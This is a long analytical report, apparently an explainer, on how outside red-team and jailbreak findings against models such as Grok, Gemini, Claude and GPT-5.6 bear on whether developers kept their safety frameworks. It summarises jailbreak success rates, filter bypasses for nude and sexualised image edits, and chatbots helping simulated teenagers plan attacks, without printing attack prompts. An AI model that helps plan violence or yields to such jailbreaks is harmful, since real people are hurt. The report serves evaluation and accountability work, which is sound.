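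The grader can change too, especially if it is another company's model that the tester reaches through an API. SecureBio used three such models as graders. If they had become stricter or more lenient, most of the scores would probably have moved in the same direction, but Gemini's went up and two others went down. A tester can check for a change in the grader more directly by saving the May answers and grading them again in July to see whether they get the same scores.

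### Checking what an API serves

These comparisons can show that something changed, but a tester may also want to know whether an API is serving the stated model at all. If the model's weights are published, the tester can download a copy, send the same harmless prompts to the copy and the API many times with identical settings, and compare how often each answer appears.

Suppose the prompt is to name a colour. The downloaded copy returns "blue" in 70 of 100 attempts, and the API does so in 45 of 100. The difference is about 3.7 standard errors, so the two are probably not the same system. Using many prompts makes the test more sensitive, because a substitute model might return "blue" about as often as the original.

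A mismatch could come from a hidden system prompt, a compressed copy of the weights or a different randomness setting, so it wouldn't show that the provider had swapped the model. It would still matter to a safety tester, since any of these differences might also change which requests the model refuses.

A closed model such as GPT-5.5 is harder to check because outsiders have no reference copy and can compare its current answers only with answers they saved earlier. Answers saved in May can show that the service has changed since then, but not that the May version was the one OpenAI assessed. To establish that, OpenAI would have to publish reference answers from the assessed version or let a trusted third party compare that version with the released one.

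*BioTIER* applies a similar idea to refusals. SecureBio calculated a "refusal fingerprint" for each model from its average behaviour on all 542 prompts. The fingerprints differed mostly in how often models refused, and less in whether they refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones. SecureBio then compared the July fingerprints with the earlier ones and found that Claude Opus 4.8's had hardly changed. A stable fingerprint is some evidence that the safeguards stayed the same, but a developer could replace the weights and keep much the same refusals.

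### When "that was another version" is not an answer

Google replied that Kevin Esvelt had used an earlier Gemini model. That would be a good reply if he had claimed that the newest Gemini gave those answers, but it is weaker if the complaint is that Google's products gave dangerous help. The New York Times doesn't say which version he used or whether people could still use it. A company can fairly ask critics to test its current product, but someone looking for dangerous help will use any available version that gives it.

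The problem is clearer in the newspaper's test of Claude. Claude refused questions about a crop disease but offered reporters an older model that answered them, so the reporters found the weaker safeguards without having to search for them. According to Esvelt, Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to block that subject.

Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. A reasonable argument for this is that a less capable model may need fewer safeguards, and letting people fall back on one avoids blocking harmless research. The switch would do little harm if the older model could give only a vague or useless answer.

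But a less capable model can still give away more, because it refuses less often. In SecureBio's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1 percent of the dangerous prompts, compared with about 95 percent for Opus 4.8. The New York Times doesn't name the older model that answered its reporters, so these figures may not apply to it. Still, if the older model gave a useful answer to the same question, the newer model's refusal seems to have prevented little harm. To show otherwise, Anthropic would have to show that the newer model's answer would have been much more dangerous.

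A developer's claim about one snapshot therefore differs from a claim about its safeguards as a whole. An outsider can't refute "GPT-5 refuses these requests" with an answer from GPT-5-mini, the ChatGPT fallback that NBC News jailbroke about half the time. But if a company claims that its safeguards keep dangerous help away from the public, the fair way to test that claim is to use the most weakly safeguarded version it still offers that is capable of giving such help. The tester would have to show that the answer was dangerous, not just that the model was willing to answer.

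### What a tester should record

Testers can prevent many of these disputes by recording the system's configuration when they test it. They may be unable to reconstruct it later, because the developer can change a filter or withdraw a snapshot without notice.

| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The full version name that the service gives, and the release month if the developer reuses the name |
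| Routing | Any notice that a different model answered |
| Classifiers | Whether each refusal came from the model's own text or from the service |
| System prompt | The full text, or a note that the tester couldn't see it |
| Reasoning and tools | The exact setting, the tools available and any limits on time or tokens |
| Surface and account | The app, API or cloud platform, the type of account, and any warnings or restrictions |
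| Date | The time of every request, in the order the tester sent them |

The tester should also record the prompts, every answer including refusals, the number of runs, the grading rule and the version of any automated grader. SecureBio published much of this for BioTIER, including the dates it ran each model, the three models that graded the answers and the order in which it applied its grading rules.

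A tester who can't publish dangerous transcripts can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly be different if the contents changed. A government institute that later receives the transcripts can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published. This doesn't prove that the conversations are genuine, but it prevents the tester from secretly improving the evidence after the developer replies.

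Outside testers usually can't tell which version of a hidden classifier was running, or whether the developer changed it during a test. Only the developer can supply the dates of such changes. OpenAI made a useful start in August 2026 by labelling the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol "July" and "August" in its system card. A public log dating each change to the safeguards would help more, and it could leave out any details useful to an attacker.

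## Tests of protections outside the catastrophic-risk frameworks

The disputes over GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about weapons and hacking. Outsiders also test for more common harms, such as fake nude photos, sexual content that reaches minors, encouragement of self-harm and help with ordinary violence. Companies also make public promises about these harms, mostly in usage policies, terms of service and statements to the press.

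### Usage policies and safety frameworks

A usage policy mainly restricts what customers may do with a product, whereas a safety framework sets out what the developer must do. If a customer gets Claude to write pornography that Anthropic's usage policy forbids, the customer has broken the policy, but Anthropic has broken a promise only if it also told the public that Claude would refuse.

OpenAI says it uses human oversight and automated filters to prevent images that violate its terms of service, which ban erotica and extreme gore, according to TechCentral.ie. Strictly, OpenAI is claiming only that it uses these safeguards, so one forbidden image doesn't refute the claim, but a high failure rate would make it misleading.

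These harms are also smaller in scale than those the frameworks cover. TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!* reports that in June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over usage linked to violence, and that eight months later the person linked to the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI said it hadn't told the police because nothing pointed to an imminent attack. Eight deaths are far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and below the 50 in California's law. A company could therefore do badly on every test of this kind and still fully comply with its framework.

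In one respect, these tests are easier to interpret than the weapons tests, because a single successful answer is enough to cause harm. A weapon requires many answers, so a ban could still stop a user who has only a few of them. Banning someone who has already generated a fake nude photo comes too late for the person in the picture. People also share much of this material in private messages or keep it in private cloud storage, where it is harder to detect, according to a Google study described in Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). The generator's own filter may therefore be the best chance to stop it.

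### Reuters' tests of Grok

In the summer of 2025, xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. By January 2026 people were using it to undress women in photos, Euronews (2026) reports, and xAI was also under pressure over sexualised images of children. On 9 January it limited the image tools to paying subscribers, according to Fortune (2026). Five days later the social network X, where Grok has a public account, announced a further restriction, saying it had taken "technological measures to prevent the Grok account" from editing photos of real people in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026).

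Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested Grok. They uploaded photos of themselves, asked Grok to edit them, and told it in invented scenarios that the people shown had not agreed or were especially vulnerable. In the first round of tests, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82 percent, according to Android Headlines. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok edited some photos even after reporters said the subjects were abuse victims. xAI therefore can't explain these results by saying Grok assumed consent.

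It is less clear that these results contradict X's promise. X had referred to "the Grok account", and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters report, says that the public account was no longer producing such images in the same volume. The reporters seem to have got their images from the chatbot. If so, the announcement may have been literally true, and the 82 percent figure describes the chatbot, which X never promised to fix. Few people who read the announcement would have noticed the difference between the account and the chatbot, and it is unlikely to matter to someone whose photo a stranger has altered.

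xAI had also called earlier failures "isolated" and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). That statement followed reports about images of minors, while the reporters' photos presumably all showed adults, so the test can't directly refute it. But 45 successes in 55 attempts is a poor result for a company that had just said it was urgently fixing its safeguards.

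Other testers got similar results, so the high rate is unlikely to be due only to how Reuters' staff worded their requests. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that people could still make sexualised images with Grok after the January restrictions. Reporters at The Guardian uploaded pictures of fully clothed women and asked Grok's image tool to put them in bikinis. LBC reports that the tool went further and made short videos of the women undressing.

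Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January because of earlier reports about images of women and children, not because of these tests. LBC presents X's restrictions as a response to the investigation. The tests could still help Ofcom judge whether the restrictions worked.

Grok's image safeguards failed again in July, by which time xAI was called SpaceXAI. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard got such images from Grok with a fairly simple jailbreak that had already worked on ChatGPT. This was a different failure, because the January promise concerned edited photos of real people and Mindgard's images didn't need to show anyone real.

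### Claude Opus 4.6 and explicit text

In August 2026, TechCrunch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 would write sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's usage standards forbid. The model complied with all ten of TechCrunch's direct requests, according to DoNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 被曝易遭越狱生成露骨色情内容* (2026), a short summary labelled as machine-written. An anonymous researcher in the UK had found a jailbreak that worked on Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, but the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 resisted it.

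Ten successes out of ten suggest a high compliance rate, though a model that complied only 74 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing them (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Whether TechCrunch started a new conversation for each request matters more. If it did, Opus 4.6 complied without a jailbreak. If the requests came after the researcher's technique had already weakened the model's refusals, they show only that the technique was reliable. DoNews mentions both the direct requests and the jailbreak without explaining how they are related.

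Anthropic acknowledged the problem, called it a low-harm jailbreak and said it was improving its safeguards with each new version. On this view, the finding does not show how well the separate safeguards for higher-risk subjects, such as biological weapons, work.

That is mostly right for Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model under its ASL-3 standard. The model refused nearly all of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, so a model that writes pornography on request can evidently still refuse most questions about pathogens.

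The reply works less well for the other two models. Haiku 4.5 doesn't have the ASL-3 protections and refused fewer than half of the same prompts. Opus 3 predates them. Anthropic could say that these models are too weak to need much protection, but that is a different argument from saying separate safeguards cover the dangerous subjects.

The safeguards also partly overlap, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse both pornography and weapons requests. If the researcher's technique overcame weapons refusals too, an attacker would face one fewer barrier. TechCrunch's ten requests can't show whether the technique would do so.

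The reply also doesn't address the original complaint, which was about sexual content. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) points out that all three models were still available through Anthropic's API, and two of them through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms. It also says that Anthropic seems not to have given the researcher's report a real answer, and it raises the risk to minors. If the harm is low, Anthropic can reasonably fix other things first, but it was still selling access to models that readily produced content its own standards forbid.

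### White Circle's tests of image generators

In October 2026, news outlets reported that White Circle, an AI security company, had got OpenAI's and Google's image generators to produce nudity that their filters should have blocked. The company had published a preprint in September and then tested newer models as well. It used an automated search built from freely available models. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* gives the attack success rates:

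| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

The failure rate more than doubled for both companies. Infobae reported in its headline that the attack got nudes from ChatGPT in 13 percent of cases, but that figure matches only DALL·E 3, a much older OpenAI model, which failed 13.3 percent of the time. The headline therefore overstates the failure rate of OpenAI's newer models and omits the more worrying result, that their failure rate was rising.

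White Circle counted an attack as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules. If the images were independent, a 20.7 percent success rate would mean that about 7 percent of individual images broke the rules (1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.20). The three-image rule is reasonable because someone who wants one such picture can ask again. The success rates describe a specialised attack, not what ordinary users will see, and the study didn't document any victims.

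They also can't be compared directly with Grok's 82 percent, because Reuters counted sexualised images and White Circle counted nudity. Reuters' reporters mostly just asked for the images, while White Circle had to search for ways around the filters, so the products in January and October could differ even more than the numbers do.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* described the new model's safeguards as built on the same foundations as the previous model's, with additions for new risks. White Circle's results don't contradict this, because OpenAI could have added every safeguard it mentions and still released a model that was easier to trick. White Circle also used the public API, and ChatGPT itself may have further filters. But a reader would expect the old safeguards plus extra ones to work at least as well as before, and on this test they worked less well.

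Nobody has established why. White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that the companies put more work into capability than into safeguards, but Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* notes that neither explanation is proven. OpenAI and Google did not initially answer questions from the technology news site Ars Technica about the results. White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent testing, which would probably benefit his company. The company planned to release its code so that developers could repeat the attacks. One of its engineers said the field has no agreed minimum standard for such tests, which makes it hard to say what failure rate would be acceptable.

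### Chatbots and planned violence

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, tested how chatbots respond to teenagers who seem to be planning an attack. They tried ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025, using 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* says the scenarios included school shootings and knife attacks.

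The testers posed as 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland. Antena 3's *Investigație CNN* reports that each conversation had four questions. The testers first asked questions that suggested a troubled state of mind, then asked about past acts of violence, and finally about specific targets and weapons. The published rates cover only the last two questions.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half the time. Perplexity and Meta AI did worst. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped, and Claude was the only one that reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. CCDH describes the eight as "regularly willing" to help in its summary, which beSpacific reposted as *Killer Apps*.

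Gizmodo considered the results surprising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The testers probably scored few answers. If they ran each scenario once, they had 36 per chatbot, and the margin of error on a rate near 50 percent would be about 16 percentage points either way. A sample that size would be enough to distinguish Meta AI's rate from Claude's, but not to rank chatbots with similar scores.

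The study also seems to have lacked a control. Some of the answers were public information, such as the addresses of a senator's offices. A chatbot that gives such an address to everyone fails differently from one that recognises a threat and helps anyway. The testers could have asked the last two questions without the earlier ones and compared the answers. They could also have included harmless questions about hunting or political history. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said Claude's results showed that the risk was "entirely preventable". The results show that a chatbot can refuse most such requests, but without harmless questions nobody can tell how many innocent users it would turn away.

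Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with what some of the companies promise. Meta told AFP that its policies "prohibit our AIs from promoting or facilitating violent acts", that it had strong protections and had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. This rule covers the AI's behaviour, so Meta can't say that only the user broke it. In one test, the user asked how to make women "pay" and wanted a map of a high school and a nearby place to buy a gun. Meta's AI offered "some top options to consider", according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

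The results are a weaker guide to how careful a company is in general. Claude did best on violence, yet Opus 4.6 readily wrote explicit text a few months later. A low score in one area may mean the developer worked on other risks first, and it is little evidence of whether the company tested for biological weapons as it had promised.

How a company responds to a problem it already knows about is better evidence of how careful it is in general. Character.AI, which lets users create and share chatbot characters, helped with targets and weapons 83.3 percent of the time in the CNN tests, and CNN also found characters based on real school shooters. The platform's terms ban content that is excessively violent or promotes violent extremism. Futurism had reported such characters to the company in December 2024, according to its article *Character.AI Still Hasn't Fixed Its School Shooter Problem We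 Identified in 2024*. Character.AI deleted the ones Futurism had listed, but more than a year later a simple keyword search still turned up others under the killers' names.

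## What a contradictory finding shows about adherence

Character.AI's failure to clear out characters based on school shooters looks careless, but it doesn't show that the company broke a safety framework, and most outside findings about weapons and hacking have the same gap. To get from a finding to a breach, a critic has to answer six questions, roughly in this order:

1. Did the outsider test the same system that the developer assessed?
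2. Does the framework cover the harm?
3. Did the model really pass the threshold, or the safeguards really fall short of the promised standard?
4. Would the testing effort that the framework required have revealed the problem?
5. What did the developer know when it released the model?
6. What did it do once it had the finding?

### Trying the questions on a Gemini jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared the safeguards of four leading models. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each model. It called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro,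 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused dangerous prompts far more often in July than in May, apparently because of a new filter outside the model. FAR.AI's Gemini result could therefore depend on whether it ran its attacks before or after that change. If it ran them before, Google could answer critics by saying that the product had since improved. But Google also decided to release the model before the change, so the older version would be the fairer one for judging that decision.

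What a finding shows about adherence also depends on the type of harm. FAR.AI's requests covered ordinary explosives as well as weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot that explains how to make a bomb has failed badly, but a framework written for catastrophes may not cover it.

Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case before a broad release. A $278 jailbreak would badly damage a safety case that relied on refusals, but not one that relied on the model knowing too little to help. Anthropic's standard is easier to apply. In an earlier document on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic said it was most concerned about techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for most questions in a domain. FAR.AI's three-quarters rule requires a larger share of requests to succeed, though a critic would still have to show that the answers were accurate.

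Google would probably have the most trouble with the question about effort. FAR.AI used techniques that anyone could look up, and an unguided random search found 18 of the Gemini jailbreaks, so a developer that had searched seriously should have found some of them. It could more easily have missed jailbreaks like those UK AISI builds, which require experts and sometimes inside information.

If Google's testers did find such jailbreaks before release, the critic would need to know what the company decided and why. OpenAI knew about UK AISI's universal jailbreaks when it released GPT-5.6, and it published this and its reasons for releasing the model, so a later tester's discovery of another one would not show that the company hid anything. A developer that never looked for a flaw is more at fault than one that looked and missed it, but outsiders can rarely tell which happened.

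Asking what happened afterwards is worthwhile even if all the other answers favour the developer, because OpenAI, for one, has promised to check evidence that its safeguards are failing.

### How far a finding should move belief

Most findings settle only one or two of these questions. They can still make a breach more or less likely, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. It compares the chance of getting the finding if the developer broke its framework with the chance of getting it if the developer complied:

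odds of a breach afterwards = odds before × P(finding | breach) / P(finding | compliance)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose developers release 1,000 models and break a commitment on 100 of them. Testers find a narrow jailbreak in 99 percent of the models in breach and 90 percent of the others, which makes 99 models in breach and 810 compliant ones. A model with a narrow jailbreak therefore has a 99 in 909 chance of being in breach, or about 11 percent. Finding the jailbreak barely raises the chance from the 10 percent it was before testing, because nearly every model has one.

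If testers find a low-effort universal jailbreak for 60 percent of the models in breach and 10 percent of the compliant ones, that is 60 models in breach and 90 compliant ones. The chance that a model with such a jailbreak is in breach therefore rises from 10 percent to 60 in 150, or 40 percent.

| Illustrative finding | Chance if in breach | Chance if compliant | Belief in a breach, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
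| Narrow jailbreak | 99% | 90% | 11% |
| Cheap universal jailbreak | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| A search that finds no cheap universal jailbreak | 40% | 90% | 5% |

Even given the cheap universal jailbreak, a breach is still less likely than not. But someone who distrusted the company and initially put the probability of a breach at 30 percent would raise it to 72 percent, while someone who started at 2 percent would raise it to 11 percent. Much of the disagreement about these findings probably comes from different initial estimates.

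Outside tests are also less informative about whether a developer kept its word when its framework promises little. If the developer promised safeguards that withstand persistent misuse, very few compliant models should have a universal jailbreak that is easy to find. If that share is 2 percent instead of 10, the same finding raises the probability of a breach to 77 percent. If the developer promised only significant effort, many compliant models might have such a jailbreak. If the share is 40 percent, the probability of a breach rises only to 14 percent.

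Failing to find a jailbreak is only modest evidence in the developer's favour. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had found them in every round of its testing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI calls its test a floor, meaning that a model can pass it and still be insecure.

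### Four findings

The Virology Capabilities Test doesn't show that OpenAI broke its framework when it rated o3 below High, because the test measured the model's knowledge and the threshold concerned what a novice could do with the model. Critics have a somewhat better argument about how much testing OpenAI did. Ho and Berg counted four biological evaluations for o3 and o4-mini, compared with ten for Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI hadn't promised a specific number. Determining whether OpenAI broke its framework would require knowing how much o3 by itself would help a novice, which Active Site's trial couldn't isolate.

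DeepSeek-V4-Pro had weak safeguards, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek broke a commitment. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no information from DeepSeek about whether it had tested its models for biological risk. To show a broken commitment, we would need to know whether the company had a policy in force by May 2026 that set a standard for safeguards. If it had none, it broke no commitment, though the lack of a policy would not be to its credit.

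Amazon's finding about Fable 5 probably doesn't show a breach either. In its later account of the safeguards, Anthropic says it wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and by Anthropic's own comparison, those models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. The classifiers should apparently have blocked the single exploit demonstration, but it is similar evidence to the narrow jailbreak in the example. It is also unclear whether the classifier promise in Anthropic's framework covers hacking. A firmer judgment would require knowing whether Amazon's technique also works on flaws that the other models can't find.

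The transcripts that scientists gave The New York Times show that chatbots wrote some answers experts found alarming, but they don't establish that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic broke a commitment. Because the version of the model that wrote each answer isn't identified, a critic can't tell which determination the answer is supposed to contradict.

### Failed attacks and interested testers

The example assumed that readers would hear about failed searches as readily as successful ones, but they usually don't. Suppose 20 teams independently look for a cheap universal jailbreak and only the successful ones publish. Each team has the same illustrative chance of success as before, 60 percent if the developer is in breach and 10 percent if it is compliant. At least one team will almost certainly succeed if the developer is in breach, but there is also an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least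 one will succeed if it is compliant. News of a jailbreak therefore raises the probability of a breach from 10 percent to only about 11. If readers knew that the other 19 teams had failed, the same news would be evidence of compliance.

Testers can largely fix selective reporting by publishing every result. FAR.AI reported on the two models it couldn't break and the two it could. Gray Swan, which helps other companies secure their AI systems, lists 78 model reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and promises to include all of its results. Readers have to take the company's word for that, but a missing report in a regular series is easier to notice than an experiment nobody mentioned.

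People who discover a new jailbreak sometimes keep it to themselves so that the companies won't fix it, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in May 2026. A model with few published jailbreaks may therefore be safe, or attackers may be using jailbreaks they haven't reported.

Few testers are disinterested. Cisco, AIM Intelligence and White Circle sell products or services that look more useful when models fail. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells access to its Claude models and competes with it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls the findings, but is also releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Gray Swan shows no obvious favouritism towards Nvidia, since an Nvidia model did worst on one of the main tests, following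 hidden malicious instructions 94.3 percent of the time.

A tester's conflict of interest is a good reason to ask what else the tester found and to want someone else to repeat the test, but not to dismiss a result that other people can check. AIM Intelligence's claim about Claude Opus 4.6 is weak mainly because AIM Intelligence published so little, and the claim would be nearly as weak if a university had made it.

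Experts whom the companies hire often get better access, but confidentiality agreements can limit what they disclose. David Relman signed one and couldn't name the chatbot that alarmed him. OpenAI chooses its outside red-teamers through applications and decides which projects to give them, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. This is a reasonable way to look for flaws before a release, but the company controls much of what the public hears.

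### Tests that terms of service discourage

Other tests never happen, because a researcher who jailbreaks a model usually violates the developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

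The researchers drew partly on informal conversations with colleagues, which they acknowledged left out people whom the rules had deterred completely. Those who continued sometimes chose milder subjects to avoid trouble. Much of the work also focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and attack without an account. A closed model could therefore have a clean record because fewer people were willing to test it.

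Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Those rules would typically require researchers to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts. It could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or reinstate suspended researchers through a transparent appeals process.

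Attackers might claim to be researchers. The proposal deals with this fairly well by basing protection on a person's actions, which can be examined later, and by leaving criminal law in place. Under the proposal, the company also wouldn't be the only judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

A technical safe harbour, in which a developer agrees not to ban a researcher's account, could spoil tests of the bans themselves. OpenAI counts account bans among its safeguards, and a researcher who is exempt from them can't measure how soon OpenAI would stop a real attacker. For that test, it is better for OpenAI to reinstate the account afterwards, so that the researcher can record the ban and then regain access.

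Companies have adopted some of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the researchers thought the scope was still ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour that its customers can adopt. Customers that do so agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. The announcement names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't say that Anthropic has adopted this safe harbour. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's policy at the time told researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company.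 Anthropic said it only wanted to coordinate the timing.

### Where to send a flaw report

Even researchers who aren't afraid to report a jailbreak may not know where to send it, and the same technique often works on several companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended coordination centres like those in cybersecurity. Researchers would file a standard report, and the centre would send it to everyone subscribed to the relevant tag. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama models, and a government agency to anything about hacking.

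Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 reporting systems and found little consistency. Three allow anonymous reports. One form has 53 fields and another has seven. Most systems ask for the model's name but not its version or how the researcher accessed it, although developers said they need those details to fix a problem. Outsiders also need them when a developer replies that the researcher tested a different system.

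Longpre and colleagues then built a form that produces a standard report and can send it to several developers and databases at once. They consulted 49 experts, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Using the form is optional, and it can't make a company act on a report. It could still help with adherence, because a dated report held by a third party would show when the developer learned about a flaw.

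The industry has also started to agree on how to rate jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks used for hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Like Anthropic's draft scale, it gives most weight to what a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

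### Two ways to read repeated contradictions

Critics can argue that the contradictions together show that frameworks set no real limit. When outsiders report high capability, the developer says the test didn't involve novices. When they report a jailbreak, the developer says it was narrow or that monitoring would have caught the attacker. When the jailbreak is universal, as with GPT-5.6, the developer publishes the finding and releases the model. Each of these replies can be correct. But if a developer has an acceptable reply to every result an outsider could get, the framework doesn't rule out anything outsiders can observe. OpenAI and Anthropic have also rewritten their frameworks as their models became more capable, and Anthropic weakened its commitment to hold back dangerous models.

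This argument is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on proving a single breach. But it doesn't account for cases in which companies held back. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer rule out the danger, and it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Critics could reply that a company might have done the same for commercial or reputational reasons, and outsiders can't easily prove otherwise.

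Developers can answer that the contradictions show only that perfect robustness is impossible, as they said in advance. In its June statement on Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that universal ones will probably be found eventually, and said it had made the same point at launch. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring, for which it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, nobody could release new models. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who runs Gray Swan, told The New York Times that everyone in the field recognises that guardrails are a challenge and will probably remain one for some time.

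A comparison with ordinary software supports this view. People find flaws in every web browser, and they judge browser makers by how serious the flaws are and how quickly they are fixed, rather than concluding that the makers have no security standards.

The developers seem right about narrow jailbreaks, but saying that perfection is impossible doesn't explain why a company's safeguards failed for $58. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 looking for comparable jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without success, about 50 times the cost of a jailbreak for Gemini and 240 times the cost of one for Grok. If two companies could block these attacks, the others can't blame the limits of the technology. As FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers had usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which doesn't show whether either was good enough.

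The critics' larger complaint is also partly right, especially about vague promises such as "significant effort". Developers can remedy this by stating in advance what result would count against a promise. Anthropic, for instance, could replace "very expensive" with a figure that an independent team could test after every release.

### The response as evidence

Outsiders can't see most of what a company did before a release, so how it acts afterward is often the best public evidence of whether it followed its framework. An action is good evidence of adherence if a developer that took its framework seriously would probably do it and one that didn't probably wouldn't. A statement that the company takes safety seriously isn't good evidence, because both kinds of developer would make one.

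Re-testing is better, but a developer can choose a comparison that it expects to favor it. When Anthropic re-ran Amazon's tasks on weaker models, it left out harder tasks. A developer deserves more credit if it repeats an outside test and publishes a result that weakens its own case.

A revised determination can be strong evidence of adherence when it burdens the company. OpenAI said that further evidence and evaluations led it to rate Astra Critical, which brought stricter requirements. A revision that lowers a rating, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-5 in 2025, needs a published explanation, because a careless company would willingly make the same change. Revisions are rare, though, and a company whose original ratings were right would never need one.

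Dated fixes are more common and easier to check. Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the government's directive. That was quick, but the company couldn't sell the model until it had satisfied the government, so the speed is weak evidence of how it would handle a jailbreak that didn't concern the government. A case from that spring may be more typical. The New York Times reported that the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a loophole that let people use Claude to attack computer networks, and that the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might also have blocked people who test their own defences, so leaving it open may have been sensible. If so, Anthropic could have published the decision and its date.

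The best evidence of adherence would be a dated fix that an independent team confirms on the product people use. A developer can't easily fake this, because the fix has to work when someone else attacks it. But it is stronger evidence of keeping promises after release than of proper testing beforehand, since a company could skip its evaluations and then fix problems promptly.

No well-known case fully meets this standard. UK AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's last fixes for GPT-5.5. For Fable 5, the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of what government researchers at CAISI concluded. Anthropic has since promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing and to set up a team that watches for jailbreak reports around the clock. If CAISI published its own results, with the date of each test and the number of successful attempts before and after the fix, outsiders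 could judge the response without relying on the company's account.
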